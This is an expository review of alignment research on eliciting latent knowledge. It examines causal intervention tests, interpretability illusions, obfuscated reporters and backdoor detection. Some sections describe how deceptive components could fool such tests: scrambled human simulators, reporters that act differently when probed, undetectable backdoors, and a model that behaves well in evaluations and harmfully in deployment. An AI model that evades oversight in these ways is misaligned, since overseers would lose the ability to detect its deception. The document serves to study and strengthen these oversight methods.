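One task was a version of the matching problem in which each object was a list of four numbers. A network with three layers of 16 units got more than 99% of ordinary cases right. With linear maps, accuracy for the algorithm that compares both pairs fell substantially at the third layer, which would suggest that the network no longer keeps the two comparisons separate there. With the non-linear map, accuracy was close to perfect at every layer. On an untrained network with random weights, the most powerful map still scored over 80% in the best of five runs, compared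 with about 50% for guessing.

The second task used Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. The prompt introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, then describes Kristi giving something to someone, and the model has to name Juana. The algorithm uses one internal variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. Only the two larger models learned this task. Yet with a non-linear map, interchange-intervention accuracy was 100% for untrained models of every size. After training, it was lower for the two small models, possibly because their activations become harder for the map to use late in training.

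The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map gave nearly perfect accuracy at every stage, including before training began. The linear map's accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's and was nearly perfect only at the end of training. That makes linear maps look more trustworthy, but they sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so they may also have been performing part of the task themselves.

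A third experiment has a known right answer. There are two ways to compute the same function of three facts p, q and r:

(p and q) or (q and r), which is the same as q and (p or r).

The researchers trained one network to use the first algorithm in its second layer and another to use the second algorithm. They included swaps in the training data, so each network had to respond to them as its assigned algorithm would. Linear maps gave nearly perfect accuracy for the algorithm a network used. For the other algorithm, accuracy was about 75% on the first network and 65% on the second. With the non-linear map, the scores were close to perfect for both algorithms on both networks, so the researchers could no longer tell from the test which algorithm a network had learned.

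The non-linear representation dilemma is that linear maps may miss variables that a network stores non-linearly, but Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity once non-linear maps are allowed.

### Reporters only read

An alignment map and a reporter both turn activations into values of human concepts. If either can be arbitrarily complex, it can do the reasoning itself, and someone relying on the test may wrongly attribute that reasoning to the network.

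Suppose the SmartVault's predictor computes how the diamond's case will look directly from E (someone has entered) and L (the case is unlocked), with no separate variable T for theft. A flexible map can still construct a "T" by combining E and L. When the experimenter sets this T to 1, the map writes activations that make the case look empty but leave the figure and the lamp unchanged. Checking that only the case changes in the footage was meant to reveal when an experimenter had mistaken a combination of E and L for a real T, but the check fails if some setting of the activations produces that footage, which seems likely in a large network. The experimenter may then conclude that the predictor computes whether a theft occurred, and that a reporter whose answers follow T is reading the result.

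The analogy is limited because an alignment map also writes values back into the network, which a reporter doesn't do. The proof depends on this step, since after a swap the inverse map sets the activations to ones that give the required output. A reporter can't change the predictor's output, so it can't make an untrained predictor produce the right footage. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that some reporter passes every causal dependence test, and it doesn't apply to tests that change the predictor's variables directly, without a learned map.

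The part about reading activations does apply to reporters. If the activations preserve everything about the input, a powerful enough reporter can work out from them any answer the input determines. Its answers will then depend on the activations even if the predictor is untrained.

The analogy is closer for Abram Demski's proposal, in which a search uses the reporter to choose what to write into the predictor. The theorem's map handles mismatched labels much as the bad reporter in that proposal handles its coded messages. Both rely on states that never occur on ordinary inputs, where nothing requires them to follow the network's own computation.

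### Keeping the map linear

An obvious reply is to allow only linear maps. These were enough to identify the right algorithm in the experiment with two known algorithms. Geiger and colleagues also describe earlier work on the matching task, where rotating the activations was enough to reveal the algorithm's variables in a trained network. They know of no variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly, though researchers have found non-linear storage in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences.

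*Parasite Features* (2026) shows, in theory and in experiments, that linear maps can also combine causally unrelated features to imitate the variable the experimenter is looking for. In one case, a map let the gender of a sentence's subject control whether its verb was singular or plural. Pure rotations were less flexible, but they failed to find meaningful representations in tasks that needed more than a rotation.

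In the worst-case setting, the restriction to linear maps can exclude honest translation. If the predictor stores its knowledge as a list of claims in no fixed order, no fixed linear combination of its activations will track the diamond. The restriction also allows some reporters that do their own inference, such as the linear probe that adds E and L.

Sutter and colleagues recommend choosing the kind of map case by case, and using linear maps where there is reason to think that a network stores the relevant variables linearly. This is sensible for a familiar property like grammatical number, but it is hard to see what reason we could have to expect linear storage for a kind of tampering that no human understands.

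### Testing the map on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and compare it to an argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that if implementing a computation only requires some mapping from physical states to computational ones, almost any object implements almost any computation. Geiger and colleagues grant that a network implements every algorithm the theorem assigns to it, but say that not every such claim explains anything. A good explanation should predict what the network does on inputs nobody has tried. If a child solves the matching task with shapes and faces by comparing two relations, we should expect the child to solve it with arrows too.

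The language model experiments offer some support. In the main runs, the test sentences were new to the map, but they used names it had seen in training. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing the map, even complex maps failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the non-linear map still scored perfectly, and the linear map did reasonably well.

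But the new inputs have to differ from the training inputs in the right way. In the matching task, the untrained network's score of over 80% came from examples the map had not seen in training. A map can do this without a lookup table if it learns to recover the objects from the activations, run the algorithm and write in the answer, which would work on any new example of the same kind. Changing the names presumably exposed the map because it had learned to recover only particular names from the random activations.

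The shortage of labels for hard cases is again a problem for ELK. To score a swap, the experimenter has to know what the algorithm would output, and in ELK the algorithm is a human account of how thefts, screens and cameras affect the footage. A map that does its own reasoning in human terms could therefore generalise to every kind of tampering that people can test and fail on the rest. An honest map could also fail if the predictor represents unfamiliar kinds of tampering in a format that was absent from the map's training data.

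### Whether anyone could learn such a map

Sutter and colleagues caution that the theorem proves a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data. They describe the map in the proof as an extreme form of overfitting.

They also tested the matching network against an algorithm that copies the first object and does everything else in a single step. Every kind of map scored about 50%. The non-linear map couldn't get above 55% even on its own 1.28 million training examples. When trained on only 1,000 examples, it scored over 99% on them. The network hadn't lost the necessary information, since no two of 1.28 million inputs gave the same activations. The map was probably too small to memorise that many cases.

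This caveat matters even in the worst-case setting, where a counterexample has to be something that training could produce. A table with an entry for every pair of inputs probably doesn't qualify, but the maps that matched untrained language models do, because gradient descent found them using a million swaps and a modest reversible network. Training may also miss an honest map if translating the predictor's concepts takes a very complicated one, and instead find a simpler map that does its own reasoning.

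## Interventions that act through unused or disguised pathways

Even a fairly inflexible map can mislead an experimenter. Intervening along a single direction in a network's activations, which is about the simplest linear map, can change the output through a pathway that the network doesn't use on any ordinary input. This can happen by accident in a network that nobody has tampered with, and the problem gets worse if training or a person has arranged the internals to mislead.

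### A route that opens only during the patch

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described the accidental case and called it an interpretability illusion. It combines two directions:

- A direction is *disconnected* if setting it to any value leaves the output unchanged. It may still vary with the property that interests the experimenter.
- A direction is *dormant* if swapping in its values from other ordinary inputs makes almost no difference, although some other value would change the output.

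Suppose one layer of the SmartVault's predictor holds two numbers. The first is 1 when someone is in the vault and −1 when the vault is empty, but no later layer reads it. The second is 0 on every ordinary input. Later layers do read the second number, and would erase the person from the footage if it were −1. The signal that normally makes the person appear in the footage bypasses this layer.

An experimenter patches from an empty scene, with state (−1, 0), into an occupied one, with state (1, 0), along the direction v = (1, 1)/√2. Patching along a direction replaces only the part of the state that lies in that direction:

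patched state = state + (p<sub>source</sub> − p<sub>base</sub>) v,

where p is the component along v. Here p<sub>base</sub> = 1/√2 and p<sub>source</sub> = −1/√2, so the patch adds −√2 × v = (−1, −1), and the state becomes (0, −1).

The figure disappears from the footage, as it should if v carried the information that someone is in the vault. But neither number carries that information to the output. Patching the first alone gives (−1, 0), which has the same effect on later layers as (1, 0). Patching the second alone replaces 0 with 0. The mixture works only because the patch turns variation in the first number into a change in the second.

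Patching an unused pathway can have exactly the same effect as patching the one the network uses. Makelov and colleagues give a network that takes a number x, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which is x. Only the third value transmits x to the output. Patching it from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Patching along the sum of the first two directions instead gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

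### The illusion in GPT-2

The same thing happens in a real language model, GPT-2 Small, on the kind of naming task that Sutter and colleagues used. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, John gives a bottle of milk to someone, and the model has to complete the sentence with "Mary". Earlier work found that attention heads, which move information between words, write a signal in layers 7 and 8 about whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in layers 9 to 11 then use the signal to pick the other name. Layer 8's feed-forward block, which sits between these two groups of heads, had seemed to contribute very little.

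Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find the direction in this block that best switched the model to the wrong name. They measured the logit difference, the logarithm of the odds of the right name over the wrong one, which averages about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1. They then ran the same search on the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

| What the patch replaces | Cut in the logit difference | Answers switched |
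|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the feed-forward block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its disconnected part alone | 0% | 0% |
| The whole feed-forward block | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the name-picking heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

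Most of the effect of patching the direction in the feed-forward block disappears when we remove a part of the direction that provably cannot affect the output by itself. With that part included, patching the direction cuts the logit difference by 46.7%, which at the average difference takes the odds in favor of the right name from 33 to 1 to about 6.5 to 1. This makes the direction look like a major carrier of the signal, but patching the whole block slightly increases the model's confidence in the right name. The direction in the residual stream keeps most of its effect when the corresponding part is removed.

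Feed-forward blocks can contain many disconnected directions. This one holds 3,072 numbers but passes on only 768, so at least 2,304 of its dimensions affect nothing. Some of them will vary with the signal, because the signal is in the block's input. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. They trained and tested directions on different names and sentence templates, so memorising examples doesn't explain the effect.

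They found the same pattern with facts. A patch could make the larger GPT-2 XL output Rome as the location of the Eiffel Tower, but it had almost no effect without its disconnected part. They also showed that a popular method for editing facts, which makes a small change to one layer's weights, closely resembles such a patch across a range of layers. This may explain why the method works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

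### Whether it is an illusion

The two-number example can also be interpreted as a layer with two real pathways that cancel each other out whenever the whole state changes. Patching along (1, −1)/√2 gives (0, 1), which pushes the output as far in one direction as v pushes it in the other. Makelov and colleagues accept that any one layer could have such pathways, but they think it unlikely in general. Their account predicts a misleading direction in almost every feed-forward block between two communicating components, whatever the block's weights, and it would be surprising if every such block contained pathways that cancelled almost perfectly.

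Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They regard these directions as facts about how networks represent things, and say a good method should be able to find them. Geiger also co-authored Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), the conference version of the original paper.

Their main argument is that a faithful direction can also fail a test that removes its disconnected part. In the network that copies x, the third hidden value carries the signal, but its direction, (0, 0, 1), isn't perpendicular to everything the output ignores. Removing the ignored part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching x = 5 into x = 1 with this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect remains.

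That figure depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. If the vector is rescaled to length 1, as the formula for patching along a direction requires, it gives 5, the full effect. The misleading direction leaves a multiple of the same vector, so it also gives 5 after rescaling. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the faithful one. The test therefore can't identify the faithful direction in this small network, with or without rescaling.

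Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. They interpret a patch that switches 4.2% of answers as a failure to find any structure, because the model gets 91.6% of these sentences right. In their own work on another model, patches produced the intended answer about 85% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a signal, so one can matter a lot without switching the answer by itself. This is a fair defence of the measure, but it doesn't settle whether this component matters.

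The disagreement is partly about what counts as a part of the network. Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating the hidden layer of the copying network puts the misleading direction in the place of the faithful one. In GPT-2, a similar rotation would have to mix a feed-forward block with the residual stream. They think it is reasonable to treat the block and the stream as separate, since different components seem to do different jobs.

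### Comparing a part with the whole

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) makes progress without settling what to call these directions by comparing every learned patch with whole-state patching, which copies the entire state at the same place. Whole-state patching requires no training, so its effect comes from the network alone.

Let Δ be the difference between the source and base states, and let w be the gradient of the output, which shows how strongly the output responds to a small change in each number. For small changes, patching along a direction d of length 1 has the effect

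e(d) = (w · d)(d · Δ),

while patching the whole state has the effect w · Δ. The effects of perpendicular directions that together span the state add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore exceed the whole only if the remaining parts push the output back.

In the vault example, Δ = (−2, 0) and w = (0, 1). The whole state has an effect of 0, v has an effect of −1, and the direction perpendicular to v has an effect of +1. More generally, the largest effect comes from the direction halfway between w and Δ. If the angle between them is θ, that effect is

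½(1 + 1/cos θ)

times the effect of the whole state. At the last state before the output, on tasks with two possible answers, the median angle was 79.7°, which gives a ratio of about 3.3. Most of the change in the state was in directions to which the output hardly responds.

Training finds these directions because its objective rewards them. Distributed alignment search usually minimises cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the target answer becomes more probable. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested fourteen models with between 124 million and 32 billion parameters. At the last state, some direction could have a larger effect than the whole state in 1,124 combinations of model and task, and the learned direction did in 1,096 of them. The learned direction's median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the whole state's, depending on the model. When they changed only the loss, so that it rewarded matching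 the whole state's effect, the learned direction's effect differed from the whole state's by a median of 3.0%.

Inside the six smallest models, patching a learned direction had a larger effect than patching the whole state at 16,489 of the 18,221 places that the change in the input reached. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, for example, patching the whole state at one verb in a film review had 9% of the effect of changing the entire input, while patching a learned direction at the same place had 86%. At 4,300 places, the learned direction moved the output although whole-state patching showed no significant positive effect, even in combination with another part of the layer. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of changing the input.

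These 4,300 places look like the illusion in GPT-2. Tanyel and Ayvaz say their test distinguishes places where an intervention can succeed from places where the network's own computation runs, but doesn't determine which of the two a map should show. For ELK, the places where the computation runs matter more, because a predictor's knowledge consists of what it actually uses.

### How this affects a test of a reporter

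A causal dependence test is vulnerable to the illusion in two ways, because it needs evidence about both the predictor and the reporter. Suppose a reporter answers "someone is in the vault" whenever the first of the layer's two numbers is above 0.5. The predictor's output does not depend on that number, and the second number never varies on ordinary inputs, so no variable in this layer affects both the footage and the answer.

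Patching along v changes the state from (1, 0) to (0, −1). The change in the first number alters the reporter's answer, and the change in the second removes the figure from the predicted footage. The prediction gets worse because the real footage still shows the intruder. An experimenter who looks only at v correctly sees that it affects the output, that the loss is lower when v is left alone, and that the reporter responds to v in the right direction. All of this holds even though the reporter and the predictor share no pathway here.

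Whole-state patching exposes the mistake, because copying (−1, 0) into the occupied scene changes the reporter's answer but not the footage. The check is easy to run and requires no labels. However, it replaces everything the layer holds about the scene. If the footage and the answer both change, the experimenter knows that the layer affects both, but not whether the reporter responded to the intruder or to something else that differed between the two scenes.

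### An obfuscated human simulator

In the worst-case setting, unlike the cases so far, something in the network might work against the experimenter. The Alignment Research Center received several contest proposals for detecting a human simulator by examining its internals. A simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning, so it should be possible to find that model. One could train a second network to predict human behaviour from the reporter's activations, or measure how much the reporter would have to change before it predicted people well. To distinguish predicting humans from reporting well, one could use questions on which people are unsure, or people's estimates of their own uncertainty.

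The counterexample is a simulator that gives the same answers but has scrambled internals, so nobody can easily adapt it to anything else. Its extreme form uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic method of scrambling programs. If two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, nobody with realistic computing power can tell which one a scrambled program came from. The Alignment Research Center notes that many people consider this method possible, and that simpler scrambling would defeat the proposals it received.

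Scrambling the simulator adds computation, but the translator may need far more. If plain simulation takes a million operations, scrambling multiplies that by 100, and translation takes a billion, the scrambled simulator still uses a tenth as many operations as the translator. A penalty on reporters that help predict people would push training towards the scrambled version, which wouldn't help anyone build a model of human behaviour because unscrambling it could be harder than learning such a model from scratch.

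A similar reporter defeats a proposal to penalise reporters that work with many different predictors. The penalty is meant to catch human simulators, which need only the footage and so should work with any predictor that supplies it. The bad reporter avoids the penalty by first checking that its predictor is behaving as expected and giving inconsistent answers if it isn't. An intervention also makes a predictor behave unexpectedly, so a reporter with this check could respond to a test in ways unrelated to how it answers on ordinary inputs. The fake interventions that defeat Demski's proposal are a special case of this.

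### Hiding what a variable stands for

Much simpler tricks can make a variable hard to interpret. Suppose the predictor represents theft, T, with two bits, A and B. A comes from a hash of the scene and is 1 half the time, whether or not there is a theft. B equals A if there is no theft and differs from A if there is one. T is therefore 1 exactly when the two bits differ, and the footage depends on whether they do.

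Neither bit alone carries any information about theft. Replacing A with its value from another scene changes T about half the time, whether or not the other scene contains a theft. The experimenter learns that A affects the footage but finds no property that A represents. Replacing A and B together transfers the theft perfectly, but the experimenter has to know to pair them. If the predictor spreads T over ten bits in the same way, any nine of them look random, and 1,000 variables contain about 2.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> groups of ten, too many to try. Patching the whole layer would still transfer the theft, but also everything else about the scene.

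Obfuscation extends this from one trick to every feasible test. Suppose two programs predict exactly the same footage, one by tracking the diamond and the other in some unrelated way, and we scramble one of them. A series of interventions and a rule for interpreting the results make up a procedure we can run on the scrambled program. If that procedure could identify which program we scrambled, it would break the obfuscation. So if such obfuscation exists, no feasible set of interventions can reveal whether the original tracked the diamond. This differs from the non-linear representation dilemma, where maps find too many algorithms in a network, because here feasible tests cannot find the true one.

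The argument covers only programs that agree on every input. An honest translator and a human simulator give different answers about covert thefts, so a single covert theft with a trustworthy label would distinguish them, however well both were obfuscated, but such labels are not available. The existence of an obfuscated program is also weak evidence that gradient descent would produce one. Still, researchers have shown that trained models can weaken monitors that read their activations.

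### A game between an attacker and a defender

Programs that disagree only on rare inputs need a different argument. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study them in a game about backdoors, which are hidden changes that make a model misbehave on a particular input, the trigger. The game goes like this:

1. The attacker chooses a function f, with yes-or-no outputs, and a distribution of inputs.
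2. Chance draws the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* that gives a different output from f on x* but differs from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

The defender sees the function's full description and can draw more inputs. The defender also sees the suspicious input, which makes the task easier than auditing a model in advance. Earlier work had constructed backdoors that nobody could feasibly detect in such an audit. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who chose it could present a function with an exception as the original and the one without it as the altered version.

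With unlimited computing power, the defender's chances depend on how varied the allowed functions are. The measure is the VC dimension, d, the largest number of inputs on which the functions can produce every possible pattern of outputs. The best achievable probability of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. A good defence therefore needs ε to be much smaller than 1/d.

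The winning method uses f's outputs on other inputs to predict what f would output on the suspicious input, then compares the prediction with the actual output. Suppose d is 10 and the defender uses 999 other inputs. A known prediction method then errs at most 1% of the time. If ε is 1 in 100,000, the chance that the attacker altered any of the 999 inputs is also at most about 1%. Repeating this with fresh inputs and taking a majority vote makes the result more reliable.

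The defence fails when ε reaches about 1/d. The attacker can use d equally likely inputs on which every pattern of outputs is possible. Changing the output on one of them produces another allowed function that looks as natural as the first, so the defender can only guess at random.

The result is worse for realistic defenders, who have limited computing power. Christiano and colleagues prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence works for all circuits of reasonable size. The attacker starts with a function whose outputs look random and hides it in an obfuscated circuit. The attacker then uses a version of the function's secret key that works everywhere except at the trigger, and hard-codes the opposite output there. To such a defender, the correct output at the trigger looks like a coin toss, so the wrong one looks just as plausible.

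An efficient defender could try an interchange intervention on such a circuit, so the theorem covers causal tests. If f is an honest reporter and f* lies about one covert theft, no efficient test would recognise the lie reliably in every case. The result is about the worst circuits in a very large class, which the attacker in the game builds deliberately. It doesn't show that training produces such circuits.

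Some narrower classes of functions are easy to defend. Any class that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently, and defence is sometimes easier than learning. This is true of decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, when all inputs are equally likely. A branch that asks k questions applies to a share 1/2<sup>k</sup> of the inputs, so a rare exception must be at the end of an unusually long branch, which the defender can detect by running the tree once on the input in question. The defender examines how the function reached its output and doesn't need to know the right output.

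### Asking whether the usual explanation still holds

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes an approach to ELK based on a similar idea. The method takes scenes in which the diamond appears safe on camera because it really is safe, and finds an explanation of why the predictor's computation produces that appearance. It then checks whether the same explanation applies to a new scene that also looks safe.

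The explanation for why the footage keeps showing the diamond might be that the camera records light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the footage doesn't change, but this explanation fails because the arrangement wasn't stable. It fails even if the fake is identical atom for atom. It also fails if the robber feeds the camera a recording, because the light no longer comes from the diamond.

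A causal dependence test checks whether one variable makes a difference, looking at the whole route to an output. The illusion in GPT-2 disguises that route. The usual explanation of the model's answer is that the signal travels through the residual stream, but a patch can produce the same kind of answer through the feed-forward block, which this explanation doesn't cover.

A real explanation drawn from the training scenes combines many mechanisms and may include tampering as a remote possibility. The Alignment Research Center therefore proposes a cautious rule. People choose a number ε that they are confident exceeds the share of training scenes in which the diamond looked safe for a bad reason. Any subset of the mechanisms that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the cases counts as a candidate for the good mechanisms. A new scene is suspicious if at least one candidate subset fails to explain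 it.

Suppose ε is 0.05%, and the diamond looks safe for these reasons:

| Reason | Share of training cases | Share in a quieter vault |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 99.90% | 99.95% |
| A guard stops the robber | 0.09% | 0.04% |
| Someone tampers with the camera | 0.01% | 0.01% |

In the first vault, the first two reasons account for 99.99% of cases, so they form a candidate subset that excludes tampering, and the rule flags any scene that looks safe because of tampering. Without the guard, the other two reasons account for only 99.91%, so every candidate must include the guard, and the rule passes scenes in which a guard saved the diamond. In the quieter vault, the first reason alone accounts for 99.95%, which is enough to form a candidate, so the rule also flags scenes in which a guard saved the diamond, even though the diamond is safe.

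The rule also depends on what counts as a subset. If a subset could pick out individual scenes instead of whole mechanisms, there would always be a candidate that explains any given scene with tampering and another that leaves out any given honest scene.

### Good plans that work for unusual reasons

The false alarm about the guard illustrates a serious problem, since people want an AI to protect the diamond in ways they haven't thought of. If training included no robberies, a clever new defence is as unusual as tampering, and a method that detects unusual mechanisms well will flag both.

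The Alignment Research Center suggests using a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. If the diamond is safe, both sensors look normal because it is safe, whether nobody came or a new defence stopped the robber. If a robber tampers with both sensors, each looks normal because of its own tampering, and the only common cause is further back, in the robber's plan. Tracing the two readings to their nearest common cause could therefore distinguish a new defence from a theft. The Center thought this plausible for simple kinds of explanation but mostly set it aside until it knew more about how explanations would work.

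A more basic problem is that there is no adequate definition of an explanation. Nobody expects a proof that diamonds stay where they are for a predictor that simulates physics in detail, so the explanation has to be weaker than a proof but still able to fail on a particular input. The Center had been trying to formalise this kind of reasoning, and considered another group's method, causal scrubbing, as an alternative. Researchers can work on related problems without a definition. When a language model makes a story's character answer a question wrongly, for example, they can try to distinguish cases where the model lacks the answer from cases where it represents the character as not knowing. Planted backdoors are another test case, because the experimenter knows which mechanism produced each output.

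The other is a way to find explanations, and the Center says there is a good chance that this is impossible. The theorem about circuits shows how it could fail, since an obfuscated circuit may have a good explanation that nobody can feasibly recover. The Center remained optimistic partly because, in the examples where its own methods for finding explanations failed, gradient descent also seemed unable to learn an honest reporter, even with correct labels. If that is true in general, every approach to ELK that relies on training a reporter would fail in those cases too.

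## Truth probes checked by steering

Linear probes are the simplest reporters that researchers have built for real language models. A probe takes the dot product of the activations h with a learned direction w and labels a statement true when w · h is high. To check the probe causally, researchers shift the activations along w and see whether the language model's output changes.

If w is a linear probe's weight vector, adding αw to the activations raises the probe's score by α times the squared length of w. This is true even of a probe trained on random labels. A linear probe therefore always passes the part of a causal dependence test that concerns the reporter, so steering can only provide evidence about whether the language model uses the direction.

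### A score for causal influence

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *MechELK*, use steering to decide whether a language model knows an answer that it doesn't give. They start from a question, a list of possible answers, and the correct answer, y*. By their definition, the model has latent knowledge of y* if it gives a different answer, but some linear function of the activations at some layer is higher when the question is followed by y* than when it is followed by any other answer on the list. Their procedure has three stages:

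1. *Locate.* A sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary) extracts features at every layer. The procedure keeps the 20 features that differ most between the prompt ending in y* and the prompts ending in other answers. It also picks the layer where copying in activations from the prompt ending in y* does most to raise the probability of y*.
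2. *Verify.* For each feature, the procedure pushes the activations a small distance ε forwards and backwards along the feature's direction v, and calculates a causal knowledge score, [P(y* | h + εv) − P(y* | h − εv)] / 2ε. It keeps features that score above 0.15.
3. *Elicit.* It adds up the directions of these features, weighted by their scores, pushes the activations along the total, v*, and records the model's new answer.

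Park and colleagues set ε to 0.1. If the two pushes give y* probabilities of 0.44 and 0.40, the score is 0.04 / 0.2 = 0.2, and the feature passes.

The main results range from 79.6% to 87.4% correct across three sets of questions and three models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which learns a probe without labels, gets 65.9% to 81.2%. CCS comes from *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), though Park and colleagues credit it to a 2023 paper. The Verify stage seems to matter, since without it the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on questions that invite common falsehoods drops from 82.3% to 76.1%, and the false positive rate rises from 12.7% to 24.3%.

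Some of the headline figures don't match the tables. Park and colleagues report an average accuracy of 84.7%, which they put 6.2 points above CCS, but their six main results average 83.4%, which is 9.4 points above it. They also report 34% fewer false positives than direct probing, although a fall from 28.4% to 12.7% is a 55% reduction. Two of these three errors understate the method's advantage, but the errors make the other results harder to trust.

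### Where the proof fails

Park and colleagues offer a proof that if any feature passes the threshold, the model has latent knowledge of y*, and that v* is the direction that reveals it.

The start of the proof is sound. If small pushes along several features each raise the probability of y*, so does a small push along v*. The rate of increase is the sum of the squared scores, so features scoring 0.2 and 0.3 give a rate of 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13.

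Park and colleagues then use the implicit function theorem to conclude that some larger push makes y* the most probable answer. That conclusion doesn't follow from a positive slope at the starting point, because the probability of y* could rise from 0.10 to 0.30 and level off while a wrong answer stays at 0.60.

Even a push that made y* the top answer wouldn't complete the proof. Their definition of latent knowledge concerns how activations differ between prompts without any push, but the proof's conclusion about what the activations along v* contain is based on what v* does to the output. For example, pushing along a dormant direction could make "Canberra" more probable and earn a high score, even if the activation along that direction is 0 on every ordinary prompt. The activation would then be 0 for Canberra, Sydney and every other answer, so it couldn't show which one is correct.

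The Locate stage rules out this example because it selects features that differ between prompts. But it considers only the size of the difference, not the sign. A feature can be weakest on the prompt ending in the correct answer and still raise that answer's probability when the experimenter strengthens it. If such a feature is the only one that passes, v* may rank the correct answer last.

The result also does not hold when the model already answers correctly. Features can still pass the test in that case, but the definition requires the model to have given a different answer.

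For questions that the model gets wrong, the conclusion is nearly always true anyway, because almost any correct answer meets the definition of latent knowledge. Four possible answers give four points in a space with thousands of dimensions. For each point, there is a linear function that is highest there, unless the point lies in the region enclosed by the other three, which almost never happens with so many dimensions. The same argument gives such a function for each wrong answer too. The definition allows a different function for each question, whereas an ordinary probe has to use one function for all of them.

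### Certifying a false answer

Even if the definition were repaired, a high score would show only that a direction influences the output, and a direction that merely promotes a word can do that. A language model's final step compares the activations with a vector for each word in its vocabulary, so pushing the last layer's activations along the vector for "Canberra" makes that word more probable whether the question is about the capital of Australia or Peru.

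Suppose such a push, per unit of distance, adds s to the word's logit (its score before the model converts scores into probabilities) and leaves the other logits alone. If the word's current probability is p, the causal knowledge score for a small push is

s × p × (1 − p).

With s = 1 and p = 0.3, the score is 0.21, so the direction passes. With p = 0.01, s would have to be above 15 for the direction to pass. The threshold is hardest to pass when the model gives the correct answer almost no probability, which is when hidden knowledge would matter most. Park and colleagues' formal definition of the score uses the logarithm of the probability, which avoids this problem, but the formula they calculate uses the probability itself.

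The procedure can also certify a false answer, because it takes y* as an input at every stage. If an experimenter enters "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, the Locate stage looks for features that distinguish the prompt ending in "Sydney", the Verify stage keeps those that make "Sydney" more probable, and the Elicit stage pushes the model to answer "Sydney". None of these steps depends on whether Sydney is the capital. In the SmartVault, "safe" and "stolen" could both pass for the same scene, through different features.

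The reported accuracy is thus the share of questions on which a steering push chosen to produce the right answer does so. An informative control would be to run the whole procedure on false answers and count how many it certifies, but Park and colleagues don't report one. Their false positive rate is the share of cases without latent knowledge that the method wrongly accepts, and they don't explain how they established that a model lacked the knowledge.

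They also found that the directions for different phrasings of a question are very similar (their average cosine similarity is 0.89, where 1 means identical directions). They take this as evidence that the directions capture meaning. But the phrasings share an answer, so directions that only promote the answer's words would be just as similar.

In one of their case studies, a model trained to seem helpful in evaluations and act harmfully in deployment scores 0.31, and they conclude that it has latent knowledge of its harmful intent. Comparing this score with a harmless model's would make it more informative, since steering could probably get a harmless model to describe harmful intentions too.

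### Comparing the right word with a random one

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, add a control. Take the statement "The city of Riga is in Latvia". They stop the model just before "Latvia" and push the activations at the last word along a probe's direction, then in the opposite direction. Each time, they measure the change Δ in the log-probability of "Latvia" and of a random sequence of the same length. The effect they look for is

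(Δ<sup>+</sup><sub>correct</sub> − Δ<sup>−</sup><sub>correct</sub>) − (Δ<sup>+</sup><sub>random</sub> − Δ<sup>−</sup><sub>random</sub>).

If the forward push raises "Latvia" by 0.5 and the backward push lowers it by 0.3, the difference is 0.8. If a random word rises by 0.2 and falls by 0.1 under the same pushes, its difference is 0.3. Subtracting this from 0.8 leaves an effect of 0.5 specific to the correct word.

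They ran this test on 16 language models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters and three sets of statements, about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. That makes 48 combinations of model and dataset. In each, they took the five layers where the probe worked best and used the one with the median effect, so a single unusual layer couldn't decide the result. They compared four probes:

- The *mean-difference* probe uses the difference between the average activations on true and false statements.
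- A *support vector machine* is a standard linear classifier, here trained on the last word of each statement.
- *TTPD* looks for one direction for truth and another for whether the statement contains a negation.
- *sAwMIL*, their own method, considers every word and adds a third category for statements that are neither true nor false for the model, such as claims about an invented city called Staakess.

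With a push of three standard deviations of the probe's own scores, the results were:

| Probe | Average standardised effect | Combinations with a significant effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.155 | 24 of 48 |
| Support vector machine | 0.334 | 34 of 48 |
| TTPD | 0.411 | 40 of 48 |
| sAwMIL | 0.439 | 41 of 48 |

With a push of one standard deviation, the mean-difference probe had a significant effect in only 7 combinations, and sAwMIL had one in 33.

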